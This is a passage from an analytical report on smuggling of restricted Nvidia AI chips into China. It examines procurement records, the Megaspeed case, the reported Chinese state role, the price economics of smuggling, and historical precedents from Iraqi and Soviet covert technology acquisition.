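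The most detailed case is Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on the Entity List since 2001. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the university's management school bought two H200s from a little-known local firm in October for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). Some H200s entered China legally in 2026, so smugglers may never have handled these two, but the restrictions on the university applied either way. Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can deliver before they announce the winner. The firm therefore probably had the chips, or a source for them, before it got the contract, which suggests an ordinary market purchase rather than a commissioned import.

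The same university rented far more than it bought. Five contracts from 2026 gave it access to at least 56 chips: 16 H200s, 32 A100s and eight A800s. The records contain little about where the servers were.

Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. Apart from the two H200s, he itemizes three H100s for Shenzhen University, one H100 and four A100s for Wuhan University of Technology, four A800s for Beihang University, and six A100s for a public institution in Shenzhen. Including the H200s, that makes 20 chips, too few to fill three servers, or about 10 H100e. In March, Baptista had found that Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which both do military research, had made similar purchases of Supermicro machines with restricted chips.

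Other findings are more ambiguous. The Wire China identified at least 23 of Nvidia's named Chinese partners that have won bids since 2022 to supply military-linked organizations on the Entity List. The bid records do not show Nvidia products in every deal. The National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, also on the list, bought "one batch" of Nvidia graphics cards and desktop AI computers for $22,000, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The desktop computers are legal to sell to most Chinese customers, but selling them to the center requires a license. The purchase notice does not specify whether the graphics cards were the standard version, which needs a license for any shipment to China, or the version Nvidia makes for the Chinese market.

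All these purchases are tiny compared with a commercial scheme like Supermicro's, which allegedly moved about 16,000 chips in three weeks. But public procurement records establish only a minimum, because a secret program would not publish its tenders. The Chinese state could have many more smuggled chips than the records show.

They do show something about how ordinary public institutions obtain restricted chips. The buyers made little effort to hide, since the importer had already taken the legal risk. They used the same resellers and rental companies as everyone else. If the government had a plentiful secret supply for military research, a leading defense university would hardly need to buy two chips from a local firm and rent others for seven months at a time. A management school may have ranked too low to get any of it. But Costello also found that export controls caused friction and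 shortages for military buyers, although they did not cut off access.

### The Ministry of State Security's working group

On November 21, 2026, the New York Times reported that the Chinese state had helped bring chips into the country, which none of those purchases shows. The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) summarizes the account. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had been campaigning for at least two years to overcome Western export restrictions. It set up a working group under the minister, Chen Yixin. The group's tasks included helping Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into China, and it also collected intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains. Anadolu Ajansı adds that the group reported directly to Chen.

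The Times cited current and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. Such a range of sources makes it less likely that one government invented the story. But the sources may not be independent, because allied intelligence services share findings and several officials could be repeating the same one.

Chen's statements support part of the account. PTI's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) notes that he has more than once presented resistance to Western limits on technology as part of his ministry's job. In an April essay in a Communist Party journal, he called for a deeper "anti-blockade" struggle, according to a Taiwanese summary, *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* (陳, 2026). But he also wrote there about AI innovation and mastering key technologies that China cannot get from others, which is at least as much a call to build chips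 at home as to smuggle them.

China has rejected the espionage allegations as "pure fabrication", according to The Hitavada. The allegations are that its intelligence services worked with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, to collect information about the head of Nvidia. The denial does not specifically address the working group.

The published summaries also do not mention an indictment that names the ministry. The Earthmade case comes closest among the prosecutions, since an FBI official alleged that the Chinese government bought the servers. But many government agencies might buy servers, and even a proven sale to one of them would not show that intelligence officers had arranged it.

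If the account is accurate, the working group is a case of state-supported smuggling. The companies still bought the chips, and presumably paid for and used them, while the ministry contributed information, contacts or protection. Neither The Hitavada nor Anadolu Ajansı reports how many chips the group helped bring in. Its activity overlaps with the sharp growth in smuggling that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, but rising demand, much faster new chips and the US block on the H20 for part of the year could also explain that growth.

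### Megaspeed

State help could matter most to the estimates in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing capacity for AI. C4ADS, drawing on Bloomberg and the New York Times, describes it as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. These reportedly included about 136,000 GPUs (the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI), at an average of roughly $34,000 each. Its data centers reportedly hold only about 86,000. The other 50,000 are the chips in Epoch AI's list, worth about $1.7 billion at that average price.

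The gap does not prove smuggling, because some GPUs might have been in storage or transit, in a data center the count missed, or with a lawful buyer elsewhere. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it cooperated with American inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm finds all the missing chips, about two-fifths of the computing capacity on Epoch AI's list will drop off it. The firm will have to check that the GPUs are real as well as count them, since the Supermicro defendants allegedly got non-working replicas past inspectors.

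The evidence of state money is extensive but indirect. On November 20, the New York Times reported that about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding had flowed through companies associated with Alice Huang's family or business associates. The newspaper relied on corporate filings and a confidential analysis by the private intelligence firm Strider Technologies. The money paid for technology projects, including data centers that received Nvidia chips. The newspaper also found links, mostly indirect, between the family's companies and state-owned defense contractors, but no proof that the Chinese military had used the data centers.

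Other researchers have reached similar but cautious conclusions. C4ADS describes a network of owners that "may have ties" to China, and Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, uses corporate records to connect the company to "historical" state investment. The Times account does not trace the $3.6 billion to Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports, although the two sums are close. Chinese government funds also invest widely in technology, and a fund may invest for a return without directing what a company buys.

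Megaspeed also had a lawful reason to buy chips for Chinese customers, who could rent computing power abroad without a license until November 2026. Even if state-linked money helped Megaspeed grow, the purpose may have been to rent chips in Southeast Asia rather than move them into China.

American investigators have suspected Megaspeed since 2024. In May 2025, they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) takes this chronology from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice Departments issued on November 17, 2026. American and Singaporean officials made an in-person check in June 2025, which CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) also reports, and they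 interviewed Huang. So at least five months passed between the start of the investigation and Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, and another 17 before the government described its inquiry publicly.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of AI chips, but does not assert that any diversion took place (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*). The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation (Faisal, 2026,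 *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*).

Singapore is investigating Megaspeed over suspected false declarations related to server purchases (Ng, 2026, *What is Megaspeed*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in late November that the investigation would continue (The News International, 2026, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*). Singaporean prosecutors have charged four other firms with false representation and seized assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Malaysia has stepped up its own inquiries, and a Chinese national faces charges over 917 allegedly smuggled servers (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

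One Singaporean prosecution may be connected to Megaspeed. In February 2025, prosecutors charged Li Ming with fraud for allegedly misleading an American supplier about the destination of servers that went to Malaysia and then to an unidentified place. The charges do not name Megaspeed, but The Hitavada cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the matter, that Li took part in the company's major business decisions. Li's lawyers declined to comment. Epoch AI lists Li and Megaspeed separately. If the Journal is right, the two entries could belong to one network, and some chips might appear in both.

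According to public evidence, Megaspeed placed the orders and its executives bore the legal risk, but it is uncertain who ultimately paid and where the missing chips are. This is consistent with a private cloud business that diverted nothing, independent smuggling, or state-supported smuggling. Calling the operation state-directed would require evidence that officials chose the orders or the recipients, and nobody has published any.

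### Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia chips

The Chinese government also restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025, and in 2026 it licensed H200 imports only case by case. It was therefore not simply trying to get as many chips as possible.

A likely reason is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. This fits Costello's finding that military and government procurement records frequently disguised American chips inside "domestic" server systems. An exporter in California would never see these records, so the disguise may have been meant for Chinese officials who expected the buyer to choose a Chinese product.

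The import restrictions are compatible with the working group's account. A government could keep out the H20, which Nvidia had deliberately made slow, to protect demand for Huawei's chips, and still want smuggled B200s, which Huawei could not match. Different agencies may also want different things. But the restrictions make it less plausible that the whole Chinese state was working to increase the supply. They may also have accidentally increased commercial smuggling, without any official helping a smuggler, because a company that cannot import a legal chip has more reason to buy an illegal one.

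### How much state help the baseline may contain

Some smuggled chips that received state help might have reached China without it. Let *s* be the share of smuggled capacity that received help, and *m* the fraction of that share that would not have reached China without it. Private smugglers alone would then have delivered a fraction 1 − *s* × *m* of the total.

Megaspeed accounts for 111,000 of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list. If all its missing chips went to China with state help and nothing else on the list had any, *s* would be about 0.39. If none of those chips would have arrived without that help, *m* is 1 and private smugglers delivered 61 percent of the total, which is about 400,000 of Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e. If half of Megaspeed's chips would have arrived anyway, the result is about 530,000. Both figures are well inside Epoch AI's interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million,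 so uncertainty about state help matters less than uncertainty about the amount of smuggling.

That would change if the working group had also helped the buyers in the Supermicro case, though there is no public evidence that it did. Megaspeed and Supermicro together make up about 90 percent of the list, so the result would then depend almost entirely on *m*. There are reasons to think *m* is well below 1. The known smugglers had strong financial motives, and a ministry's introductions would have added little if a seller's own staff were already helping, as prosecutors allege.

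My best guess would put the reduction at less than a third, if "state help" means money, information or protection.

Every estimate of chip smuggling already includes the effect of the Chinese government's tolerance. Chinese dealers sold smuggled chips openly throughout the period, so a Chinese state buyer would gain nothing further from that tolerance. But no public case establishes that a government controlled the order and the recipient for more than a handful of chips.

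## What a willingness to overpay can buy

A commercial smuggler stops buying when the next chip would sell for too little to cover the cost of obtaining and delivering it and make up for the risk of prison. A government that wants the chips for its own use can keep buying past that point. How much this helps depends on how many more chips suppliers deliver when the price rises. In 2026, dealers in China quoted prices for some servers at about five times the American level and still had none in stock, which suggests that high prices do not quickly bring in many more chips.

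### Where a commercial smuggler stops

Smuggling one more chip is worthwhile for a private dealer if

*R* > *C* + *T* + *q* × *L*

where *R* is the resale price, *C* is the price the dealer pays for the chip, *T* is the cost of moving it and paying helpers, *q* is the chance that this chip leads to an arrest, and *L* is the sum that would compensate the dealer for being arrested. The right side tends to rise with volume. Dealers go first to the least careful resellers and the most willing insiders, and after that they have to deal with people who demand more money or are likelier to report them.

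A business will not pay more for a chip than it expects to earn from it. Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters in April 2026 that a server with eight B300 chips cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China and rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month. At that rent, the owner would need 37 months to recover the purchase price, before paying for electricity. At $3 million, a price dealers were quoting by December, recovering it would take about nine years. Unless rents have also risen sharply, few rental companies would buy at that price.

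The most a government would pay is whatever the secret program is worth to it, which could be far more than a chip can earn. But its suppliers would still weigh their own costs and risks. Overpaying helps by raising *R* enough to recruit people who would otherwise refuse.

The smuggling premium is the amount by which the price of a smuggled chip exceeds its normal price, so a chip that sells for twice its normal price carries a premium of 100 percent. The price elasticity of supply, *ε*, measures how strongly quantity responds to price:

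*ε* = percentage change in quantity supplied ÷ percentage change in price

If the elasticity is the same at every price, a rise from *P*₀ to *P* changes the quantity from *Q*₀ to

*Q* = *Q*₀ × (*P* ÷ *P*₀)^*ε*

With an elasticity of 1, doubling the price doubles the number of chips. With an elasticity of 0, it adds none.

### What smuggled chips have sold for

Epoch AI estimates that the chips in its list of cases resold for roughly 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. It gives both prices for two deals. Leslie Zhou's chips cost about $50 million and sold for $103 million, a premium of 106 percent. The broker called Mike resold $180 million worth of chips for $230 million, a premium of 28 percent. The final customers paid nearly the same price per chip, about $51,500 in the first deal and $48,000 in the second, based on Epoch AI's approximate chip counts. The premiums differed mainly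 because Mike's chips originally cost more each.

These premiums are much larger than smuggling alone should have required, according to an early estimate. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimates that if smugglers charged only enough to break even, a buyer would get 3 percent less computing power per dollar when buying through cloud companies acting as fronts, and 20 percent less when buying through shell companies. A buyer who gets 20 percent less per dollar pays 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times the normal price, so the break-even premium is about 25 percent for shell companies and, by the same calculation, 3 percent for cloud fronts. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals for the loss of 0.2 to 41 percent for cloud fronts and 0.4 to 96 percent for shell companies.

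Grunewald and Aird noted that smugglers might charge far more than break-even if demand allowed it. But if it had been easy to start smuggling, competition should have pushed the price down towards cost. Either newcomers struggled to find suppliers, or the people involved wanted more compensation for the risk than the estimate assumed. Extra money from a state would help more with compensating people for risk than with finding suppliers.

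Premiums then rose sharply in 2026. *倒卖B300*, an October report in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), followed traders in Shenzhen as prices more than doubled between April and September. By December a B300 server cost $3 million on the black market, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The table converts yuan at April's rate of 6.83 to the dollar. It uses an American price of $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 after that.

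| Date | Quoted price of a B300 server in China | Multiple of the American price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.59 million) | 1.2 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1.0 million) | 1.9 | Pan and colleagues |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 4.0 | 财经杂志 |
| October 10, 2026 | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 4.5 | 财经杂志 |
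| Early December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 | 方 |

The American price is uncertain. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives a price of about $400,000 for Nvidia's own version of the server, which would make December's multiple 7.5.

Older hardware also rose in price. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that servers with A100s, a chip by then more than five years old, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds eight chips, that is about $32,500 per H100e. A B300 server at April's price cost about $51,000 per H100e, counting a B300 as equal to a B200. A state could therefore save money by buying old chips, but it would have to move and hide about eight A100 servers to match one B300 server.

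Some quoted prices are never paid. One middleman in the 财经杂志 report spent almost two months in Shenzhen without completing a sale. He went to a hotel where the owner of some B300s was said to be staying and found 40 or 50 people waiting, and everyone he asked was another middleman. A supposed buyer sent him fake bank statements, and a supposed seller would sell him one server only if he also contracted to buy eight more for later delivery. A quoted multiple of five is therefore better evidence of scarcity than of what a large buyer would pay.

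### The cost of 100,000 chips

A server with eight B300s normally costs $550,000, or $68,750 per chip. A program that wanted 100,000 B300s, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, would need 12,500 servers, which would cost about $6.9 billion at that price. For comparison, the third phase of China's national semiconductor investment fund, set up in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $50 billion.

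| Price paid | Per chip | 100,000 chips | Share of the fund's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $68,750 | $6.9 billion | 14% |
| Twice normal | $137,500 | $13.8 billion | 27% |
| Four times normal | $275,000 | $27.5 billion | 55% |

The fund's capital is meant to be invested over many years, so spending $27.5 billion in a single year would be a heavy expense even for China, though not an impossible one if the leadership thought the program vital. The $3.6 billion in state funding that reportedly passed through companies linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive would buy about 52,000 B300s at the normal price, but only 13,000 at four times that price.

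These figures assume that someone would deliver 100,000 chips at each price. Suppose instead that smugglers would deliver 100,000 in a year at twice the normal price, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range. A government then doubles its offer to four times the normal price and has to pay every supplier the new price.

| Elasticity | Chips delivered | Total cost | Cost of each additional chip |
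|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 115,000 | $31.6 billion | $1.2 million |
| 0.5 | 141,000 | $38.9 billion | $607,000 |
| 1 | 200,000 | $55.0 billion | $412,500 |

The additional chips are so expensive because the government also pays more for the first 100,000. At an elasticity of 0.2, it spends another $17.8 billion to get 15,000 more chips. It could avoid much of this cost by negotiating with each supplier separately and keeping the terms secret, so that only reluctant suppliers got the higher price. This would be harder if the suppliers knew one another or bought from the same resellers.

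### What the price rise of 2026 says about elasticity

The price of a B300 server in China rose about fivefold between late 2025 and December 2026. If the elasticity of supply were 0.5 and nothing else had changed, smugglers would have brought in about 2.3 times as many. Yet dealers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that they had no B300s left, and that customers who couldn't wait had to accept H200s, H100s or A100s.

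The elasticity could still be above zero. Pan and colleagues attribute the early part of the rise to a crackdown on smuggling, including the prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder in March. At the same time, growing use of Chinese AI models was increasing demand. A crackdown reduces the number of chips smugglers will deliver at any given price, whereas the elasticity describes how supply responds when only the price changes. Empty shelves are also consistent with large sales, if customers bought the servers as soon as they arrived. Dealers also need time to find new suppliers and routes, so supply might respond more over several years than over a few months.

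Still, there was no shortage of B300s outside China late in the year. According to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), which draws on CNBC, sellers offered thousands of them after the United States restricted remote access in November. The chips had been meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. 方 reports that the price of renting a B300 in China rose almost 10 percent after mid-November, while the American price fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19.

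Moving one of those servers from a lawful seller to a buyer in Shenzhen could earn up to $2.45 million before expenses. If dealers were still short of stock, the difficulty and danger of diversion probably limited supply. A state could pay even more, but at these prices commercial smugglers can already afford to bribe employees and make elaborate arrangements. A state's willingness to overpay therefore gives it less of an advantage over them than it would have in 2025, when the premium on a B300 was about 17 percent.

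Even if paying more did not increase the supply of smuggled chips (an elasticity of zero), a richer buyer could get more of them by outbidding other customers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 280,000 chips to China in 2025. A government that took 100,000 of them would have a large stock for a secret program without any increase in smuggling. For such a program, the government's ability to take over part of the trade unnoticed matters more than whether overpaying expands it.

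### What Russia's imports can and cannot tell us

Russia is a natural comparison because its government needed foreign electronics for weapons after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and had good reason to overpay for them. Sanctions did not cut off the supply. According to a US Senate investigation cited in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), Russia imported $8.8 billion worth of materials needed for military production between January and October 2023. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency identified 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 percent of them American.

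A determined government can evidently spend $8.8 billion on sanctioned goods in less than a year, enough to buy 128,000 B300s at the 2026 American price. But the total combines price with quantity. If Russia paid double the normal prices, it received goods normally worth only $4.4 billion. Estimating elasticity would require knowing the markup and the change in quantity since before the war, and allowing for tighter enforcement.

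Even a good estimate for Russia would probably be too high for AI chips, because most of the electronics in a missile are easier to obtain. Manufacturers sell nearly a trillion chips a year, and a small percentage are AI processors. The rest are mostly cheap parts, such as microcontrollers and power-management chips, that also go into cars, household electronics and medical devices. They have many sellers and often substitutes. Congress noted in its 2018 export control law that unilateral controls on widely available goods are generally less effective.

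AI servers, by contrast, come from only a few manufacturers. A weapons factory can also accept small deliveries from unrelated sellers and mix similar parts, whereas a training cluster needs thousands of compatible chips in one place and people who can keep them running. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and that diverting large, complex ones is "a recipe for failure". The company has an interest in saying so, and Chinese demand for smuggled servers suggests that buyers can manage without its help. But repairs and spare parts would add to the cost of a covert program, and paying smugglers more would not secure help from the manufacturer's engineers.

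### Limits on what money can buy

Nvidia rations its chips rather than auctioning them. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that demand far exceeded supply, so the company had to choose among customers at roughly the prices it had set. Money is not its only criterion. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company has set a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese business for partners that rent out its chips abroad. It has also reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. A high bid in Shenzhen gives dealers more money but does not move the buyer up Nvidia's queue. The government could instead pay a premium to existing owners, such as the data centers that were selling B300s in November, although those owners would also have to worry about where their chips went.

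Offering more money also doesn't necessarily get an order past a compliance department. In October 2023, according to prosecutors, the group around Matthew Kelly, a New York marketing executive, ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a license for China. One company's compliance checks stopped the sale, and an attempt to order another 500 servers also failed. The group was offering about $227,000 a server, close to the normal price for eight H100s. Offering twice as much might not have helped, because an unknown customer who volunteers to pay double gives a compliance officer another reason to ask questions.

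High prices also attract people whom a secret buyer would rather avoid. In the 财经杂志 account, restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners rushed into the B300 trade. Server owners could not tell customers from competitors and feared that someone would report them. One middleman searched public customs and tax records for trading companies that had suddenly paid large sums, because he thought they might have bought B300s and need his services. He hoped for a commission of about 33,500 yuan ($5,000) a server, roughly 0.2 percent of the October price. People like him have a financial motive to find hidden buyers and little to lose by talking about them, so foreign intelligence services could learn a lot from their gossip.

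A large state purchase would also raise prices for Chinese companies, many of which are important to the government's plans for AI. Some belong to the state, and Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that banned chips reached one of these. If supply hardly responds to price, the secret program would mostly get chips that the companies would otherwise have bought. Beijing could instead save money by ordering the companies to hand over chips they already have. But many more people would then know about the program, and the companies might stop paying smugglers for chips that the state could take.

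A buyer should pay no more for a smuggled chip than it would cost to replace it with chips made in China, including the extra cost of housing, powering and programming them. If five domestic chips at $20,000 each could replace a B300, with $50,000 in extra costs, the ceiling would be $150,000. The quoted price in December was $375,000 a chip, so either real costs are higher than in this example or buyers could not get enough domestic chips. Semafor's *supply crunch drives nvidia prices in china* supports the second explanation, since it describes large Chinese technology companies scrambling for Huawei's chips in April.

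The ceiling may fall as Chinese production grows. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. This shift would reduce the premium on smuggled chips and leave more of them for a state buyer. But domestic chips can replace smuggled ones in a covert program only if the government can hide them too. If inspectors counted every chip that left a Chinese factory, a smuggled B300 might be worth far more to the program than to any company.

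## What intelligence services and state-owned fronts add

Money does not help much when a manufacturer rations its chips or a compliance officer rejects an order. Intelligence services have other ways around these obstacles, and several governments have used theirs to buy foreign technology in secret. The Soviet Union, which ran one of the largest such programs, used its officers mainly to obtain samples and documents and left most of the bulk buying to private traders. AI servers are bought in bulk, so a state buyer might depend on much the same people as commercial smugglers do.

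### What a state could bring to a smuggling scheme

| What a state brings | Limit on commercial smuggling it relaxes | What would still limit volume |
|---|---|---|
| Patient capital | Brokers can order only what they or their customers can finance | The number of servers that sellers will release |
| Long-lived companies with real customers | Sellers distrust new firms that place large orders | The share of its chips a company can divert before someone notices |
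| Recruited insiders | Compliance staff reject or report orders | Other employees and outside inspectors |
| Warning of investigations | Seizures and arrests cost smugglers stock and suppliers | Investigations that the service does not know about |
| Protection from prosecution | Helpers want high pay for the risk of prison | Helpers abroad, whom the state may be unable to protect |

Iraq gave its purchasing network capital that few brokers could have raised. Iraq was deep in debt after its war with Iran, but the Atlanta branch of Banca Nazionale del Lavoro (BNL), an Italian state-owned bank, agreed to lend it about $2.16 billion for industrial goods between February 1988 and April 1989. The branch was authorized to lend Iraq only $150 million, according to exportcontrols.info's case study *BNL*. By the time American officials raided the branch in August 1989, it had paid out all but $600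 million of the industrial loans. Iraq spent the money on civilian goods and on equipment for its missile and nuclear programs.

Smaller chip brokers, such as those in the Hao Global case, seem to depend on their customers' money. A front company with state capital could order before it had a customer, wait months for delivery and survive the loss of a shipment. Yet the Southeast Asian firm in the Supermicro case allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers in two years, so some commercial schemes can evidently raise money too. State capital would probably enlarge small schemes more than large ones.

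Iraq also used money to make suppliers dependent on it. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright 2001) describes H&H Metalform, a German firm with seven people and sales of about 1 million Deutsche Marks in 1984. Three years later, Iraq offered it a contract for machines worth 27.4 million marks. Banks would not lend H&H the money to build them, so Iraq's procurement chief, Safa al Habobi, lent it 5.5 million marks and took a half share in the firm for ten years. H&H then supplied missile parts and introduced Iraqi buyers to German experts on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. A state could make a small server reseller dependent in the same way, but it could hardly do so with Nvidia or Dell.

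In October 1987, a company that Iraq secretly controlled bought an established British toolmaker, soon renamed Matrix Churchill. The public story was that European and Middle Eastern investors were rescuing a troubled business. According to exportcontrols.info's *Matrix Churchill Group*, by 1989 a little over £10 million of the company's annual turnover of about £40 million came from Iraq, so most of its trade was with other customers. By the end of 1992, international inspectors had found 150 of its machine tools in Iraq and were looking for another 100.

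A cloud company could follow the same pattern, renting out most of its chips honestly and diverting the rest. If it diverted a quarter, roughly Iraq's share of Matrix Churchill's turnover, it would have to buy 400,000 B300s to divert 100,000. Those would cost about $27.5 billion, as much as 100,000 chips at four times the normal price, but the other 300,000 would earn rent. A state would probably need several such companies, because 400,000 chips is about three times as many as Megaspeed reportedly imported in four years. Each company would also have to hide any Chinese parent, since having one would trigger the American license requirement.

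A company with real customers also has employees who may reveal what it is doing. Two senior Matrix Churchill officials told British intelligence about Iraq's purchases, and BNL employees gave American officials the information that led to the Atlanta raid. The British government nevertheless approved most of Matrix Churchill's exports, so Iraq got its machines, but not secretly. The Congressional Record gives two supposed reasons for the approvals: British intelligence was learning about Iraq's network from the company's employees, and the British machine tool industry needed the orders.

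A state's intelligence service could recruit insiders to help it get past compliance checks. Commercial smugglers allegedly had inside help already, but an intelligence service might recruit people who would refuse a broker's bribe, for example by appealing to their loyalty or threatening their relatives. It could also place insiders years before it needed them. But an insider who approves an order does not increase the number of chips for sale, and may not be able to prevent a later inspection by someone else.

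Advance warning of an investigation would mainly reduce losses. American officials began looking into Megaspeed at least five months before Nvidia stopped selling to it, long enough for a warned company to protect some of its stock. Intelligence can also help with the purchase itself. Weiss recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that in 1972 the Soviet Union secretly bought a quarter of the American grain harvest while listening to the grain dealers' telephone calls. But grain was legal to export, and its many sellers did not necessarily know what the others had sold. Nvidia supplies the chips for every B300 server, so it is much better placed to notice an unusual total.

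A government can protect its own officials from foreign courts more easily than it can protect foreign helpers. American prosecutors charged al Habobi over the BNL loans but never caught him. A government can also use a prisoner exchange to recover someone who has been caught, as a more recent Russian case shows. In December 2022, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges against five Russians and two Americans over a network built around two Moscow companies, Serniya Engineering and Sertal. Russian intelligence services allegedly directed the companies, which bought electronics and test equipment for the military. Estonian border officers had stopped one defendant, Vadim Konoshchenok, on his way to Russia with about 35 types of semiconductors and other components. Prosecutors suspected him of being a Russian intelligence officer. Estonia extradited him to the United States, which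 returned him to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

The prospect of such an exchange might persuade some people to work for less, or to take risks that a broker could not pay them to take, but it would do little to persuade a Taiwanese reseller or an American employee who wanted to keep living at home. Konoshchenok's small components were also much easier to carry across a land border than thousands of AI servers.

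### Soviet purchases of samples and bulk goods

Much of what the West learned about Soviet purchasing came from inside the KGB, the main Soviet security and intelligence service. In 1981, French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who evaluated acquired technology, and he supplied about 4,000 documents. The US Department of Defense published a detailed account in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). That paper is unsigned, but the CIA's head of analysis hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that his agency had written it. The paper was meant to persuade Western countries to guard their technology more carefully and may overstate the damage, though many of its figures come from Soviet reports.

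The paper describes two programs. In the first, the Military Industrial Commission collected requests from weapons ministries for specific documents and equipment. It issued more than 3,500 requests a year in the early 1980s, and collectors met roughly a third of them each year. Weiss gives a higher success rate for the KGB's technology collectors, two-thirds to three-quarters. Both figures could be right if unmet requests stayed on the list. If each request had a one-in-three chance of being met each year, the share met within three years would be 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent.

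Intelligence services were very good at this kind of collection. Soviet officers and their East European allies took part in about 90 percent of the acquisitions Moscow considered most significant. One item was often enough. Copying the design of a single American machine for testing memory chips saved several hundred person-years of work, and Soviet engineers made a modified copy of Intel's 8080A microprocessor. In many cases a document was enough. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, worked for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981, and the United States assessed that his information advanced Soviet radar technology by about five years.

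The second program bought manufacturing equipment in large quantities. Over about a decade, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, some of it not export-controlled. In one year in the early 1970s, the equipment it acquired illegally included 99 diffusion furnaces, 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 10 for aligning the patterns on chips. According to the US Department of Defense, private traders arranged or helped with most of this trade, and more than 300 firms in over 30 countries took part.

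Soviet officials, some of them intelligence officers posing as trade officials, told these traders which goods they wanted and agreed on a fee. The traders then arranged the purchase and shipping themselves and had little contact with the officials. The fees were "lucrative, but not outrageous" and could rise if a job became riskier. This kept Soviet officials out of trouble but left the traders exposed to ordinary customs enforcement, which, according to the paper, was a better defense against the traders than counterintelligence.

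Richard Mueller, a West German trader, illustrates the strengths and limits of this arrangement. He controlled more than 75 firms in six countries, and between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983, he tried to send seven large VAX computers and related equipment to the Soviet Union, but Sweden and West Germany seized much of the shipment. Integrated circuits were much smaller and easier to move in bulk, and trading companies may have shipped as many as 100 million a year to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

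For AI chips, the second program is the better precedent. A government with one of the world's largest intelligence services still relied on profit-seeking traders when it wanted many copies of the same machine. It was a steady customer that paid reliably, which probably increased the volume, but it did not replace the traders with a different kind of supplier. The record of commercial AI chip smuggling is therefore more relevant to a state buyer than it would be if intelligence officers had usually moved bulk goods themselves.

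Accounts differ on how much the Soviet Union gained. According to the 1985 paper, the equipment helped cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years. Weiss reports that Roald Sagdeev, science adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, later put the gap in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. The two estimates may cover different things, such as the best Soviet factories and the computers in ordinary use. But Sagdeev also said that the country had no domestically made supercomputer, and Soviet spies did not acquire the designs for one. A supercomputer was the closest equivalent at the time to a large AI cluster.

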